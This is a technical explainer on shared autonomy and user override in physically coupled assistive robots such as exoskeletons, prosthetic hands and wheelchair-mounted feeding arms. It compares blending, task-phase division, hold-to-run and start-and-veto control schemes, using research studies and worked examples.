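# Shared autonomy and user override in wearable and assistive robots

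## Robots attached to the body and why they act partly on their own

A physically coupled robot is one that its user wears, or that works in contact with the user's body, so that its motion acts on that body. Examples include powered leg frames for people with paralysis, motorised prosthetic hands, extra arms worn on a harness, and arms that carry food from a plate to a wheelchair user's mouth. Most have more joints than their users can control one by one, so software supplies the rest of the motion. Engineers call this shared autonomy, meaning that the user's commands and the robot's own decisions together determine how the robot moves. Shared autonomy can restore lost abilities or add new ones. But because the robot makes movements on or near the user's body that the user did not specify, the user needs some way to stop or change them.

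### The devices

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that lies along the wearer's limbs and moves with them. Eve, a leg exoskeleton from the company Wandercraft, has 12 motors and keeps its own balance, so a person without control of their trunk can stand at a kitchen counter with both hands free. The wearer directs it with a remote controller. Wandercraft (2026) announced in August that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared Eve for adults with spinal cord injuries at any level, for use on level floors inside and right next to a building.

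Arm exoskeletons follow the wearer more closely. *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes one with seven joints that adds power to the wearer's intended movements. Its controller measures the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles and estimates the torque they produce at each joint. It then uses these torques to calculate the force at the hand, and uses that force to calculate the acceleration the hand should have.

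Engineers at the University of Utah fitted a commercial prosthetic hand with fingertips that sense pressure and nearby objects, then trained a neural network to move each finger to the right distance for a firm grasp (University of Utah, *U engineers give a bionic hand a mind of its own*, 2025). The wearer still has to start the grasp. The controller detects this from a very slight twitch in a muscle that flexes the hand (Michigan Public, 2025).

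Supernumerary robotic limbs are extra arms, legs, hands or fingers. In *Human augmentation by wearable supernumerary robotic limbs*, Prattichizzo, Pozzi and colleagues (2021) point out that an exoskeleton copies the structure of the limb inside it and a prosthesis replaces a lost one, whereas a supernumerary limb adds joints that the wearer has to control alongside the natural ones. The Robogami Third Arm, which Mete, Bolotnikova and colleagues (2026) present in *Reconfiguration of supernumerary robotic limbs for human augmentation*, is a stack of folding modules that weigh 150 to 250 grams each. With two modules on the chest, it holds a coffee cup steady while the wearer's hands are busy.

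The last family consists of arms that stand beside the user and touch the body only for part of a task. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-jointed arm mounted on a wheelchair or a hospital table, with a fork in its gripper and a camera near the wrist. The user chooses a piece of food using a phone or tablet, and the arm spears it and brings it to the user's mouth. One man with quadriplegia ate ten meals this way at home over five days.

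### More joints than commands

An arm with seven joints has 3^7 = 2,187 configurations even if each joint has only three positions, which is far too coarse for bringing a cup to someone's lips. With ten positions per joint, there are ten million. Users only have to adjust the arm from its current position, and they usually steer the gripper while software works out the joint angles. According to *Exploring AI-enhanced Shared Control for an Assistive Robotic Arm* (2023), picking up an object and putting it somewhere else still requires control of seven quantities: three directions of travel, three of rotation, and the opening and closing of the fingers.

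The input devices control far fewer dimensions at once than the arm can move in. A wheelchair joystick controls two, as *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) notes, and most participants in a home study described in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) could manage only one or two. The standard remedy is mode switching, where the same joystick moves the gripper sideways and forwards in one mode and tilts it in another. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) points out that someone with a one-dimensional device has to switch among six modes to place and orient the gripper. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) describes how this works on the common sip-and-puff interface, which users operate by breathing through a tube. The modes scroll past on a screen, and the user exhales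 when the right one lights up, then inhales or exhales to move the arm back and forth within that mode. *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living* (2021), which mentions a tongue interface for a seven-jointed arm, calls mode switching tedious and mentally taxing.

Users are also limited by how fast they can issue commands. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paralysed man wore two fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes each. The sleeves pick up the faint muscle activity that remains when he tries to move his hands, and a classifier turns it into gestures that drive a wheeled robot with an arm. To keep stray signals from moving the robot, the software sends a command only when at least 6 of 11 successive readings agree. That takes 240 to 440 milliseconds, so he can issue two to four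 commands a second. If each command were a yes or no, selecting one of the 2,187 coarse configurations would take twelve commands, or three to five seconds, and a single reach passes through many configurations. His gestures carry more information than a yes or no, so selection would be faster than this, but still slow. Loosening the filter would also speed up his commands, but it would cause movements he didn't intend.

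Users find their own ways around the shortage. The man who ate ten meals at home sometimes distrusted the robot's automatic approach to his face and wanted to steer the arm himself, which normally took a tiring series of separate movements. He changed the arm's resting position until rotating one joint brought the fork straight to his mouth, so he could control the whole approach with a single button.

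The problem is worse for extra limbs, because their wearers are already using their bodies. In Prattichizzo and colleagues' review, wearers control one pair of robotic arms with their feet, curling their toes to close the robotic hand, and can't do much else with their feet while steering an arm. Wearers also can't see a limb on their back, and faster commands would not solve that. Mete and colleagues therefore assign tasks in that region to the software, unless the wearer has some other feedback about where the limb is.

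### How a robot infers what the user is after

If the user can send the robot only a little information, the robot has to decide the rest itself, so it must estimate what the user is trying to do. Losey and colleagues call this intent detection. The intent can be a simple trigger (move or don't move), a choice from a list of grips, or a quantity that changes from moment to moment, such as the force the wearer is trying to exert.

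For reaching and grasping, the usual clues to the user's intent are the start of the movement, the camera's view of the scene, and the user's gaze. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (2016) combined the first two. Two people with tetraplegia controlled a robotic arm with brain signals. The system inferred from the arm's path when they meant to interact with an object, and a vision system that tracked the objects then helped position the hand for a stable grasp. Both people moved objects more successfully with this help.

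One common method is to assign a probability to each possible goal and update it as the user moves. By Bayes' rule, a goal's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance of seeing this movement if that were the goal. Suppose a cup and a phone stand on a table, and the robot starts by giving each a probability of 50%. The user's hand then drifts left, which is three times as likely if the user wants the cup as if they want the phone. This raises the cup's probability to 75%, and a second movement that is also three times as likely for the cup raises it to 90%. Robots often give more help as this probability rises, but the rules for how much help to give vary considerably between designs.

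The same arithmetic can also produce errors. If the phone lies behind the cup, reaches for either one look alike at first, so a robot that acts early may assist the wrong reach. A goal missing from the list gets no probability, however clearly the user is heading for it. Systems that learn from data how signals relate to goals have a similar weakness with intentions outside their training, as Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*. Signals from muscles and the brain are also noisy, and they vary between people and within one person. Gaze is less noisy but ambiguous, since people look at many things they don't want to reach for, such as a film during dinner.

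Cameras make more obvious mistakes. Reflections on the forehead of Nanavati and colleagues' home user caused false face detections, so a caregiver put a cap on him. Sometimes the robot detects a signal correctly but misinterprets it. In *WAFFLE* (2025), a study of when a feeding robot should offer the next bite, participants opened their mouths in anticipation while the fork was still on its way, and this clear invitation to feed them made the robot stop.

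### What contact changes

The wearer of an exoskeleton can't step back from a wrong movement the way a factory worker can step back from a robot arm, because the exoskeleton is attached to their body. A wheelchair user can't drive away from an arm bolted to the chair either, and a person with a high spinal cord injury may be able to turn their head and do little more.

The robot may also be holding the person up. Wandercraft's Eve carries wearers of up to 100 kilograms, and cutting its power mid-step could drop the wearer, so engineers have to design a movement for stopping such a machine. Wandercraft also relies partly on a trained companion. According to its *A new way to move*, the companion must stay within arm's reach whenever the wearer walks, and must first pass a physical test of whether they can keep hold of the device if the wearer loses balance.

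An exoskeleton that pushes at the wrong moment also affects its wearer before they can object, whereas a wrong guess by a robot across the room leaves time to intervene. In Harvard SEAS's *Can AI Make Wearable Technologies and Assistive Devices More Helpful?* (2026), Patrick Slade, who builds wearable robots at Harvard, says that a motor on the body can make movement harder when it is out of step with the person. Nanavati and colleagues' arm aborts its approach to the face when the measured force passes 1 newton, roughly the weight of 100 grams, compared with 4 newtons for its ordinary movements. But a force limit acts only after contact, so it cannot prevent a fork from hitting an eye. Their home user refused the automatic approach in poor lighting for that reason.

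The stop buttons used in industry also pose a problem, because they require a free hand. The user of a feeding arm may have no working hand. Voice control and mouth joysticks are alternatives, but participants who used them could not control their devices while chewing or talking. Wearers of a third arm have two good hands, but they wear the arm so that they can use those hands for other tasks.

One advantage of contact is that force passes both ways, so the robot can sense the wearer pushing against it. Losey and colleagues treat this push as a source of information about intent in its own right.

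### Stopping a cup on its way to the mouth

Suppose a wheelchair-mounted arm is bringing a cup of tea to its user's mouth after a single command. An override is any input from the user that takes precedence over what the arm would otherwise do. If the user wants the cup a little lower, or back on the table, the override is a redirect, which changes the path or the goal while the action continues. If the user starts coughing and no longer wants the tea, the override is a cancel, which ends the action. After a cancel, the arm still has power and is holding a full cup a few centimetres from the user's face, so it needs a rule for what to do next.

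An emergency stop is cruder because it halts the machine whatever it is doing, even backing away. People other than the user can also trigger it, such as a caregiver who sees something going wrong. Nanavati and colleagues let users pause the robot, send it back or redirect it at any time from a phone or tablet, and made the emergency stop a separate physical button within the user's reach. Their pause was milder than a cancel, since the arm held still and the app offered a choice of what to do next.

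The distinctions matter because users interrupt for different reasons. The same team and one of their collaborators, a man with quadriplegia, listed what can go wrong during a meal. The user may no longer want the bite, may be coughing, may have been drawn into a conversation, or may have pressed the wrong button. A user in conversation probably wants the fork to wait, and would be annoyed if the food went back to the plate. A robot whose only override is an emergency stop would freeze in place in all of these cases, and also whenever the user asked for "a little lower".

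*Acting Thoughts* (2017) describes a robot that pours a drink, tracks the liquid level with a camera, and stops when the level passes a mark the user chose beforehand. This stop is not an override, because the user sends no command at that moment. A robot can have good automatic stops like this and still give its user no quick way to override it.

That robot then did nearly everything itself. It brought the drink to the user, found the mouth by camera and made the drinking motion in front of it, with a success rate of 90%. The man in Yang and colleagues' study also drank with a robot's help, but he steered it by gesture, while software helped line it up with objects, drive it between rooms and keep it from hitting things. Steering takes far more effort per sip, but it means that when the arm moves near him, he has usually just told it to. The 2017 robot spares its user almost all of that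 work, but its whole approach to the face is motion the user did not command, including in the one attempt in ten that fails.

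## Four ways to divide action between user and robot

Suppose a robotic arm is bringing a cup of tea to a wheelchair user's mouth, and the user sends no command for two seconds. Some arms would stop, some would continue, and some would do one or the other depending on the stage of the task. The response depends on how engineers have divided the action between user and robot, and it matters a great deal to people who may cough, faint or lose contact with the controls.

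Four schemes are common. In blending, the controller continuously combines the user's command with the robot's own, and the robot's command still applies when the user gives none. In division by task phase, the user controls some stages and the robot controls others, so the effect of giving no command depends on the stage. In a hold-to-run scheme, the robot moves only while the user keeps giving a command. In a start-and-veto scheme, one command starts an action that continues unless the user cancels it.

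Designers can combine these methods. Hold-to-run and start-and-veto determine when the robot may move, while blending determines its speed and direction, so an arm can blend two commands and still move only while the user holds a button. Farhadi and colleagues also describe a parallel arrangement, in which the user might position the gripper while the robot controls its angle and grip force. If the user then gave no input, the gripper would stop traveling but might keep rotating.

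### Blending

When both sides contribute to the same movement, the controller needs an arbitration rule, which decides at each moment how much each side's command counts. The usual rule is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a)·u_user + a·u_robot

Here u_user is the velocity the user asks for, u_robot is the velocity the software would choose, and u is the velocity the arm carries out. The weight a runs from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the user's command has no effect. According to *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), shared autonomy still typically takes this form. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) point out in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* that many older methods are special cases of it. For instance, when a robot takes over completely near its target, a jumps from 0 to 1.

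In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, the same two researchers proposed that *a* should depend on the robot's confidence in the goal it has inferred. Their 2012 experiment used a simple measure of confidence, c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the target and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 50 centimetres, confidence is 0.2 at 40 centimetres and 0.8 at 10 centimetres.

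They then compared two ways of turning confidence into *a*, the robot's share of control. In the "timid" mode, *a* rose with confidence up to a ceiling, so the user always kept some control. In the "aggressive" mode, the robot took over as soon as confidence passed a minimum. Eight students used their own arm movements to steer a robot called HERB towards the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the software headed for the correct object from the start. In the other half, it headed for whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one.

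A task took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong prediction added 30 seconds. The aggressive mode was faster for every student when the task was hard and the prediction correct, but wrong predictions slowed it so much that it was 19 seconds slower overall. The students also said they couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether its prediction was right. The study had only eight participants, and the 19-second difference depends on the robot being wrong half the time, which is more often than a good predictor would be. In a later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that arbitration should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

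### Pulling away from a blended arm

Suppose the arm with the tea uses the blending formula. Its software moves the cup towards the mouth at 0.20 metres per second. The user has started coughing and pulls the joystick back, which asks for 0.10 metres per second away from the mouth. The robot is fairly sure that the user wants to drink, so a = 0.7. Counting motion towards the mouth as positive:

u = 0.3 × (−0.10) + 0.7 × 0.20 = −0.03 + 0.14 = 0.11 m/s

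When the user pulls back, the cup still approaches at 0.11 metres per second, compared with 0.14 if the user had done nothing. From 30 centimetres away, pulling back delays its arrival from 2.1 seconds to 2.7.

To halt the cup, the user's part of the sum must be at least as large as the robot's, so (1 − a) × 0.10 must be at least a × 0.20, which requires a to be at most 1/3. At higher values of a, the user needs a faster command. At a = 0.7 it would have to be 0.47 metres per second, which many joysticks and arms do not allow.

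The problem is worse when confidence rises as the cup gets closer. If a equals Dragan and Srinivasa's c, with D at 50 centimetres, this user can halt the cup only while it is more than 33 centimetres away. Within that distance, the robot's share outweighs the user's, and the user has the least time left to do anything else.

Many designers put a ceiling on *a* for this reason. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, set it at 0.8 so that users could always correct the arm, and could let it take over by giving no input. Correcting the arm could still take a lot of work. In one task in their study of 18 people, the target stood behind two other objects, and one version of the software had only those two on its list of possible goals, so it kept pulling the gripper towards one or the other. A participant trying to steer between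 them thought the robot was stuck in an infinite loop, and the task took longer than with no assistance. According to Belsare and colleagues, users could overcome this pull only because of the ceiling.

The robot's confidence measure helps explain why the fight was so hard. It gave a weight of 0.7 to how close the gripper was to an object and 0.3 to whether the user's command pointed the same way as the robot's. Right next to an object, a full push in the opposite direction would therefore lower the robot's confidence only from 1.0 to 0.4. A second version of the software, which looked for objects with a camera on the wrist, could add the missing target to its list, and people finished the task much faster with it. This would not help the coughing tea drinker, who isn't reaching for anything.

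### Newer rules for the robot's share

Blending can also help too little. If *a* stays near zero until the robot is confident, the user does the early part of the movement alone, which is often the hard part. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, had people line up a robot-held fork with one of three bites of food. A standard blending controller helped for only 31% of the time. It took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and by then users had already done the tedious job of turning the fork to point downwards.

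Javdani and colleagues' alternative starts helping before the goal is clear. For every possible goal, the software estimates how much effort would remain after each movement the arm could make. It weights these estimates by the probability of each goal and picks the movement with the lowest expected total. An exact solution would also have to account for what the robot might learn later, which is too much to compute. The software therefore uses a shortcut called hindsight optimization, which assumes that the true goal will be revealed after one step.

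If two bites of food lie 30 degrees from the fork's path, one on each side, and the user is equally likely to want either, the sideways pulls cancel and the fork moves straight ahead at 87% of its full speed, which is useful progress toward both. If the left bite becomes three times as likely as the right, the fork also drifts left at 25% of full speed.

This controller adds the two velocities instead of averaging them, so the blending formula doesn't apply directly. In the tea example, the cup would approach at 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 metres per second, and the user could stop it only by matching the robot's full speed in the opposite direction. If the user gives no input, the arm keeps moving towards wherever the expected effort is lowest. Javdani and colleagues made the help taper off close to a target so that users could fine-tune the position, but when the software had misjudged where a bite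 was, it could still keep returning the fork to the wrong place while the user tried to move it.

More recent systems learn both the goals and the assistance from data. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes an arm that learns from tasks its user repeats, such as opening the fridge. A separate network checks whether the current movement resembles anything the user has done before. If it doesn't, control goes back to the user. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) uses the operator's gaze and the arm's motion to estimate how likely each goal is, then sets the robot's share of control from the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 90% to 10% has about 0.47 bits, so the robot would take a larger share in the second case.

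All of these rules concern whether the robot has identified what the user wants, but a robot can identify a task correctly and still perform it badly. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) therefore measures confidence in both the identified task and the robot's ability to perform it. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, estimates which of five tasks the user is attempting. A second network then generates the arm's movements for that task. To check how reliable those movements are, the software generates four more versions from the same camera images and measures how far they spread apart, with a wide spread indicating low confidence.

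Du and colleagues tested this with 12 people who used game controllers to pick up and stack blocks with a small six-jointed arm. When the rule used both kinds of confidence, people completed 92% of the tasks within two minutes. They completed 83% when steering without help, 44% when the rule used only confidence in the user's intent, and 10% when a was fixed at one half. Participants always steered without help first, so practice may account for some of the gap between 83% and 92%, but it can't explain why the other two kinds of assistance did so much worse than none.

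Their rule also lowers a when the two commands point in different directions, which looks like a way for the user to object. The effect is small, however:

a = σ(5(p − 0.4) − δ)

Here p is the product of the two confidences, δ runs from 0 when the commands agree to 1 when they are exactly opposed, and σ is a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the robot is fully confident, a is 0.95 if the user agrees and still 0.88 if the user pulls in exactly the opposite direction. With this rule, the tea drinker could stop the cup only if p were below about 0.46.

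Users would object sooner if they could see what the robot was trying to do. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that when several objects lie in roughly the same direction, the most efficient path doesn't reveal which one the robot has picked, so users notice a mistake late and need a large correction. It proposes moving the arm so that the robot's choice is obvious. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, 25 participants needed to make fewer corrections when they could see or hear which goal the robot had inferred, through a screen or a voice.

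But none of these rules lets the user cancel the robot's action. When the user pulls away, that input is only one term in a sum, and the robot's term can outweigh it. The software also treats the pull as evidence about which object the user wants, though the user may want none of them. A blended arm therefore needs a separate input that sets the robot's weight a to zero regardless of its confidence, so that the arm stays still unless the user commands it to move.

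### Dividing the task into phases

User and robot don't have to compete over the same movement if each controls different joints at different times. Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Body, Two Minds*, built a wearable robotic hand on this principle at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It straps to the left forearm and has its own camera. The wearer moves it around with their own arm, and software trained on 250 demonstrations moves the fingers. A headset worn on the forehead detects nods and shakes of the head. The hand goes through four phases:

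1. Searching. The wearer moves the hand freely while the software checks the camera images for tools it knows. If the wearer does nothing, the hand stays open unless such a tool is within its reach.
2. Grasping. When a known tool comes within reach, the fingers close without any command, adjusting as the wearer continues to move. Silence lets the grasp finish.
3. Holding. Once the software judges the grip secure, it tightens the fingers, and the wearer hears the word "grasped". Control then passes to the wearer, and silence keeps the tool in the hand.
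4. Using the tool. A nod makes a robotic finger press the trigger of a drill, for example, and another nod releases it. Silence leaves the trigger as it is, so a drill that is running goes on running.

Shaking the head opens the hand in any phase, although the software may start another grasp once the hand is fully open. Because the wearer's own arm carries the hand, they can also override the software without a gesture, by pulling the hand away from a tool before the fingers close. The user of a wheelchair-mounted arm cannot do this.

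It seems sensible for the robot to keep hold of a tool when the wearer gives no command, since a dropped drill could land on someone's foot. But if the wearer faints with the drill on, nothing in this sequence turns it off. A designer could fix that by making the wearer hold a command for as long as the tool should run, though nodding is a poor way to hold a command.

Koczy and colleagues tested the hand with 44 people, who scooped ice cream, drilled a hole, sprayed and wiped a board, measured the temperature of water and lit candles. Each person did all five tasks three times, using a different version of the grasping software each time. The average time for the set fell by 23.3%, from 306 seconds on the first attempt to 235 on the third, and most of the gain came by the second. This drop measures how quickly people learned to use the hand. The study didn't compare dividing control by phase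 with any other scheme, so it doesn't show that dividing it this way is faster.

The three versions of the software differed in the backgrounds of their training images. The version whose images kept their plain green background completed 93.6% of tasks, compared with 83.6% and 84.5% for the others. Koczy and colleagues suspect that this version closed the hand only when the scene closely resembled its training images, so wearers had to position the hand more carefully. It also had the longest average time, 280 seconds compared with 249 for the fastest version, but times varied so much between people that this difference could be due to chance.

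Participants rated their sense of control 5.09 out of 7 on average and the reliability of the head gestures 4.84. The lower score is a concern because one of those gestures is the only command that makes the hand let go. However, it measures how reliable the gestures seemed to participants rather than how many the headset missed. Sixteen people complained that the headset was too tight, and some said it had to be tight for the gestures to register.

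The paper lists several limits of the study. All the participants were able-bodied and had two working hands, so the results don't show how much independence the device would give someone who needs it. The sessions lasted 30 to 45 minutes, which is too short to reveal fatigue or changes in trust. The hand could use only five tools, three of which the team had modified so that the robotic fingers could work them. Longer practice would probably help. Four people who knew the system better, one of them its developer, had an average best time of 58 seconds, though they could restart whenever an attempt went badly.

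### Hold-to-run

The EXOTIC, a motorised arm frame from Aalborg University in Denmark, moves only while its user commands it. Thøgersen, Mohammadi and colleagues designed it for people with tetraplegia, including those who cannot move anything below the neck (*User Based Development and Test of the EXOTIC Exoskeleton*, 2022). It attaches to a wheelchair and moves the wearer's arm at four joints, while a motorised glove closes the hand.

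The wearer controls the device with their tongue. A mouthpiece against the palate contains 18 sensors, which detect a small piece of metal fixed to the tongue. Part of the mouthpiece works like a joystick and moves the hand forwards, backwards and sideways. Other parts raise and lower the hand, turn the wrist and work the glove. The sensors respond only after a short delay, so that talking doesn't move the arm.

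Another button turns on the automation. A camera above the shoulder finds the object, and the software moves the whole arm into position to grasp it, but only while the wearer's tongue stays on the button. When the tongue lifts, the arm stops, and the wearer can correct its position manually or press the button again. The wearer can therefore move several joints with one command and stop them without giving another.

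Thøgersen and colleagues call this "push and hold" and contrast it with "point and click" systems, where the user picks an object and the robot does the rest. They object that users of point and click systems may feel that the device is acting on its own and be less inclined to see it as theirs, which could lead them to give it up. They also object that in some earlier systems the user could not stop a wrong movement before the robot reached its destination.

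They tested the EXOTIC with ten able-bodied people, who relaxed their arms to imitate paralysis, and three men with tetraplegia, one of whom used a ventilator and had no use of his arms. The frame moved at 4.5 centimetres per second, and participants brought objects to a plastic face shield instead of their mouths. These were the average times:

| Task | Able-bodied participants | Participants with tetraplegia |
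|---|---|---|
| Bring a bottle with a straw to the face | 38.7 s | 55.4 s |
| Bring a strawberry to the face | 62.7 s | 92.3 s |
| Use a scratching stick | 70.3 s | 106.7 s |
| Press a wall switch | 34.3 s | 41.4 s |

The able-bodied group had five training sessions and the men with tetraplegia had three, so the gap in their results doesn't tell us much about disability. The glove also gripped too weakly for the men's stiff fingers. When they dropped something, an experimenter put it back in the hand and the attempt continued, so the times reflect the arm and its controls more than a complete, unaided drink. Even so, a man who could not move his arms brought a bottle to his face by controlling the device with his tongue, and all three men said they could imagine using it every day. The trials show that push and hold is workable, but not that it is better than point-and-click, which they did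 not include.

The scheme depends on a command the user can sustain. A user can rest their tongue on a button for several seconds, but muscle and brain signals are harder to keep up. Moving a cup 30 centimetres at the EXOTIC's speed takes 6.7 seconds, so the man in Yang and colleagues' study, at two to four commands a second, would have to produce 13 to 27 commands in a row. If the software failed to recognise one in twenty, the arm would stutter about once each time it brought the cup to his mouth.

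Hold-to-run also assumes that the input will stop when something goes wrong, so the robot keeps moving if the user's hand spasms around the button or the switch jams.

### Start-and-veto

A start-and-veto scheme requires much less of the user. *Augmented Body Communicator* (2025) is a system for people who can't gesture with their own arms. The user picks a movement on a screen and confirms it, and a robotic arm near the shoulder performs it. Clicking anywhere on the screen during the movement stops and locks the arm. In *VoiceGuard* (2026), the user tells a wheelchair-mounted arm what to do in ordinary speech. The software sets limits on the task before the arm moves, and the user can stop the arm by voice at any point. An arm exoskeleton for people who have had strokes uses brain and eye-movement signals to start and stop a programmed movement.

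These vetoes address Thøgersen and colleagues' safety objection, at least when they work, but not the objection that the device seems to act on its own. Because the robot continues without further commands, the user has to watch it and be ready to step in, which also takes effort.

That can be awkward when the user has only one way of giving commands. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026), the user starts the arm by looking at a picture of a task for long enough, then watches the arm and corrects it. Gaze is the only input, so a user who looks away from the arm to send a correction briefly stops seeing what it is doing.

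A separate cancel button avoids this conflict. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that helps a person with limited mobility at home. The operator steers it with a joystick and by breath, and has an extra button at the chin. Pressing the button cancels everything the robot is doing and cuts off the operator's control signal until they press it again. A stray breath therefore can't set the robot moving again just after the operator has stopped it, but the operator must reconnect before redirecting the robot.

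If the interface misses a command under hold-to-run control, as in the EXOTIC, the arm stops when it should have moved, which is a nuisance. Under start-and-veto, a missed cancel leaves the arm moving when it should have stopped. Users notice every unwanted pause immediately, but a fault in detecting cancels may stay hidden for months, until the first time the user needs to cancel.

### When the user faints, looks away or loses the interface

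The table compares how the four schemes would behave without extra safeguards. For division by phase, it uses the KTH hand as the example, since other devices could divide the task differently. A lost interface here means one that has gone dead, for instance because of a flat battery.

| Scheme | Effort | Speed | User faints | User is distracted | Interface is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | Steering, with help | Fast if the robot has the right goal, slow if the user has to fight it | Robot continues towards the goal it inferred | Robot continues if the user stops steering | Robot continues, and the user can't steer |
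| Division by phase (KTH hand) | Moving the arm, plus a few head gestures | Depends on how quickly the wearer finds a good position | Hand keeps its grip, and a running tool stays on | Hand may grasp a known tool that comes within reach | Hand keeps its grip, and the wearer can't open it |
| Hold-to-run | One sustained command | Every lapse in the command causes a pause | Robot stops, if the command lapses | Robot stops if the user lets go, but not if they keep holding | Robot stops |
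| Start-and-veto | One command, then watching | Limited mainly by the robot | Robot finishes the action | Robot finishes the action | Robot finishes the action, and the user can't cancel |

In an emergency, blending resembles start-and-veto, even though it appears to keep the user involved. With a at 0.7, the cup keeps moving at 70% of the robot's chosen speed if the user faints. The controller receives the same input from a user who is happy with the help and has let go of the joystick, as Belsare and colleagues encouraged their users to do.

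Engineers can fix the problems in the last column more easily than those in the others. If the interface sends the robot a regular signal while it is working, the robot can stop when the signal disappears. This doesn't help when the user faints, because the interface keeps sending the signal. Only a scheme that requires the user to do something can detect that the user has become unable to do it.

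This is the best argument for hold-to-run, and it is strongest when the robot is close to the face. It is weaker when stopping can be dangerous, as with a leg exoskeleton in mid-step, and for people who tire quickly or whose signals drop out so often that the arm would hardly move. These people may realistically have to choose between start-and-veto and having a caregiver do the task.

A robot can use different schemes for different parts of a movement. An arm could carry the tea most of the way after a single command, wait 10 centimetres from the mouth, and cover the rest only while the user held a button. At 4.5 centimetres per second, the user would have to hold the button for 2.2 seconds per sip, which is a small effort. A user who began to cough could stop the arm by letting go.

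## How much independent action users want, and what it gains them

Studies only partly support the idea that users prefer an arm that brings a cup of tea after a single command to one they must steer the whole way. Some people want to give one order and leave the rest to the robot. Others rate an arm that does nearly everything no higher than one they drive themselves, and some choose less help than would get the job done best. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate three results: how well the task gets done, how much work it takes, and how far the user feels that they did it.

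### Performance, workload and the sense of agency

Researchers measure task performance by recording how often the user succeeds, how long the task takes, or how far the gripper travels.

Workload is the effort a task demands. Researchers measure physical workload by counting the user's commands or timing how long the user spends giving them. They measure mental workload with questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX, in which people rate how demanding a task was, or by adding a second task. For example, someone might press a button at every beep while reaching for a box with a prosthetic hand. Slower presses suggest that the hand is taking up more of their attention.

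The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action oneself. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes two ways to measure it. One is to ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". The other is to ask them to estimate the delay between their input and the movement that follows. When they caused the movement, they tend to underestimate the delay, an effect called intentional binding. This second measure picks up a feeling that people may not be able to report, whereas the questionnaire records their considered judgement.

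A leading theory holds that people compare the result they expected with the one they got, and feel less in control when the two differ noticeably. If so, a robot can reduce its user's sense of agency even when it helps correctly, because the arm goes somewhere slightly different from where the user pushed it.

Users may be satisfied with a robot without feeling in control of it, as passengers can be with a train. But some users want a robot largely because it would let them act for themselves. A man with quadriplegia who helped Nanavati and colleagues design their feeding robot had sometimes gone without food because he disliked having other people feed him. He said that with a robot, "it would be me feeding me".

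### Steering an arm or clicking on a target

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) is an early comparison of manual and autonomous control. Ten people with spinal cord injuries used a six-jointed robotic arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks, picking up household objects from a high shelf and a low one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one mode. Manual users moved and turned the gripper themselves, one direction at a time. Autonomous users clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm went and grasped it.

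Users of the autonomous mode needed much less effort, but the evidence on speed is less clear. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues described the autonomous mode as faster in an earlier conference paper on the same study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. The 2012 article reports comparable completion times by the end of the study, after manual users had become much quicker with practice.

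The saving in effort did not make people more satisfied. On a questionnaire about how the arm affected their competence, adaptability and self-esteem, scored from −3 to +3, manual users averaged 2.19 and autonomous users 2.00. This does not show that people preferred manual control, because the gap is small compared with the differences between individuals and each participant used only one mode.

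In the conference paper, users who needed more clicks were less satisfied, and the correlation was much stronger in the group using autonomous control (−0.90) than in the group using manual control (−0.30). Kim and colleagues concluded that people tolerate their own poor performance better than the robot's. Only ten people were split between the two groups, so each correlation rests on a handful of points. The conclusion is still plausible, because a manual user who misses the cup can try something different, whereas an autonomous user can only click again.

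### Who decides during a meal

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, had ten wheelchair users each try several levels of autonomy in a robotic arm that fed them fruit from a fork. In the low-autonomy version, users chose whether the fork should spear the fruit vertically or at a tilt, how it should present the food, and when it should approach. In each of three other versions, the software made one of these decisions. Each of those three versions ran once normally and once with a deliberate mistake, which the robot corrected after one try. Eight more people with impairments watched the versions on video.

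The ratings did not differ significantly between levels of autonomy. Participants agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had used earlier, but automating one decision did little to reduce that effort. This makes sense if the main burden is watching the screen at all, because a user with two decisions left still has to watch for them.

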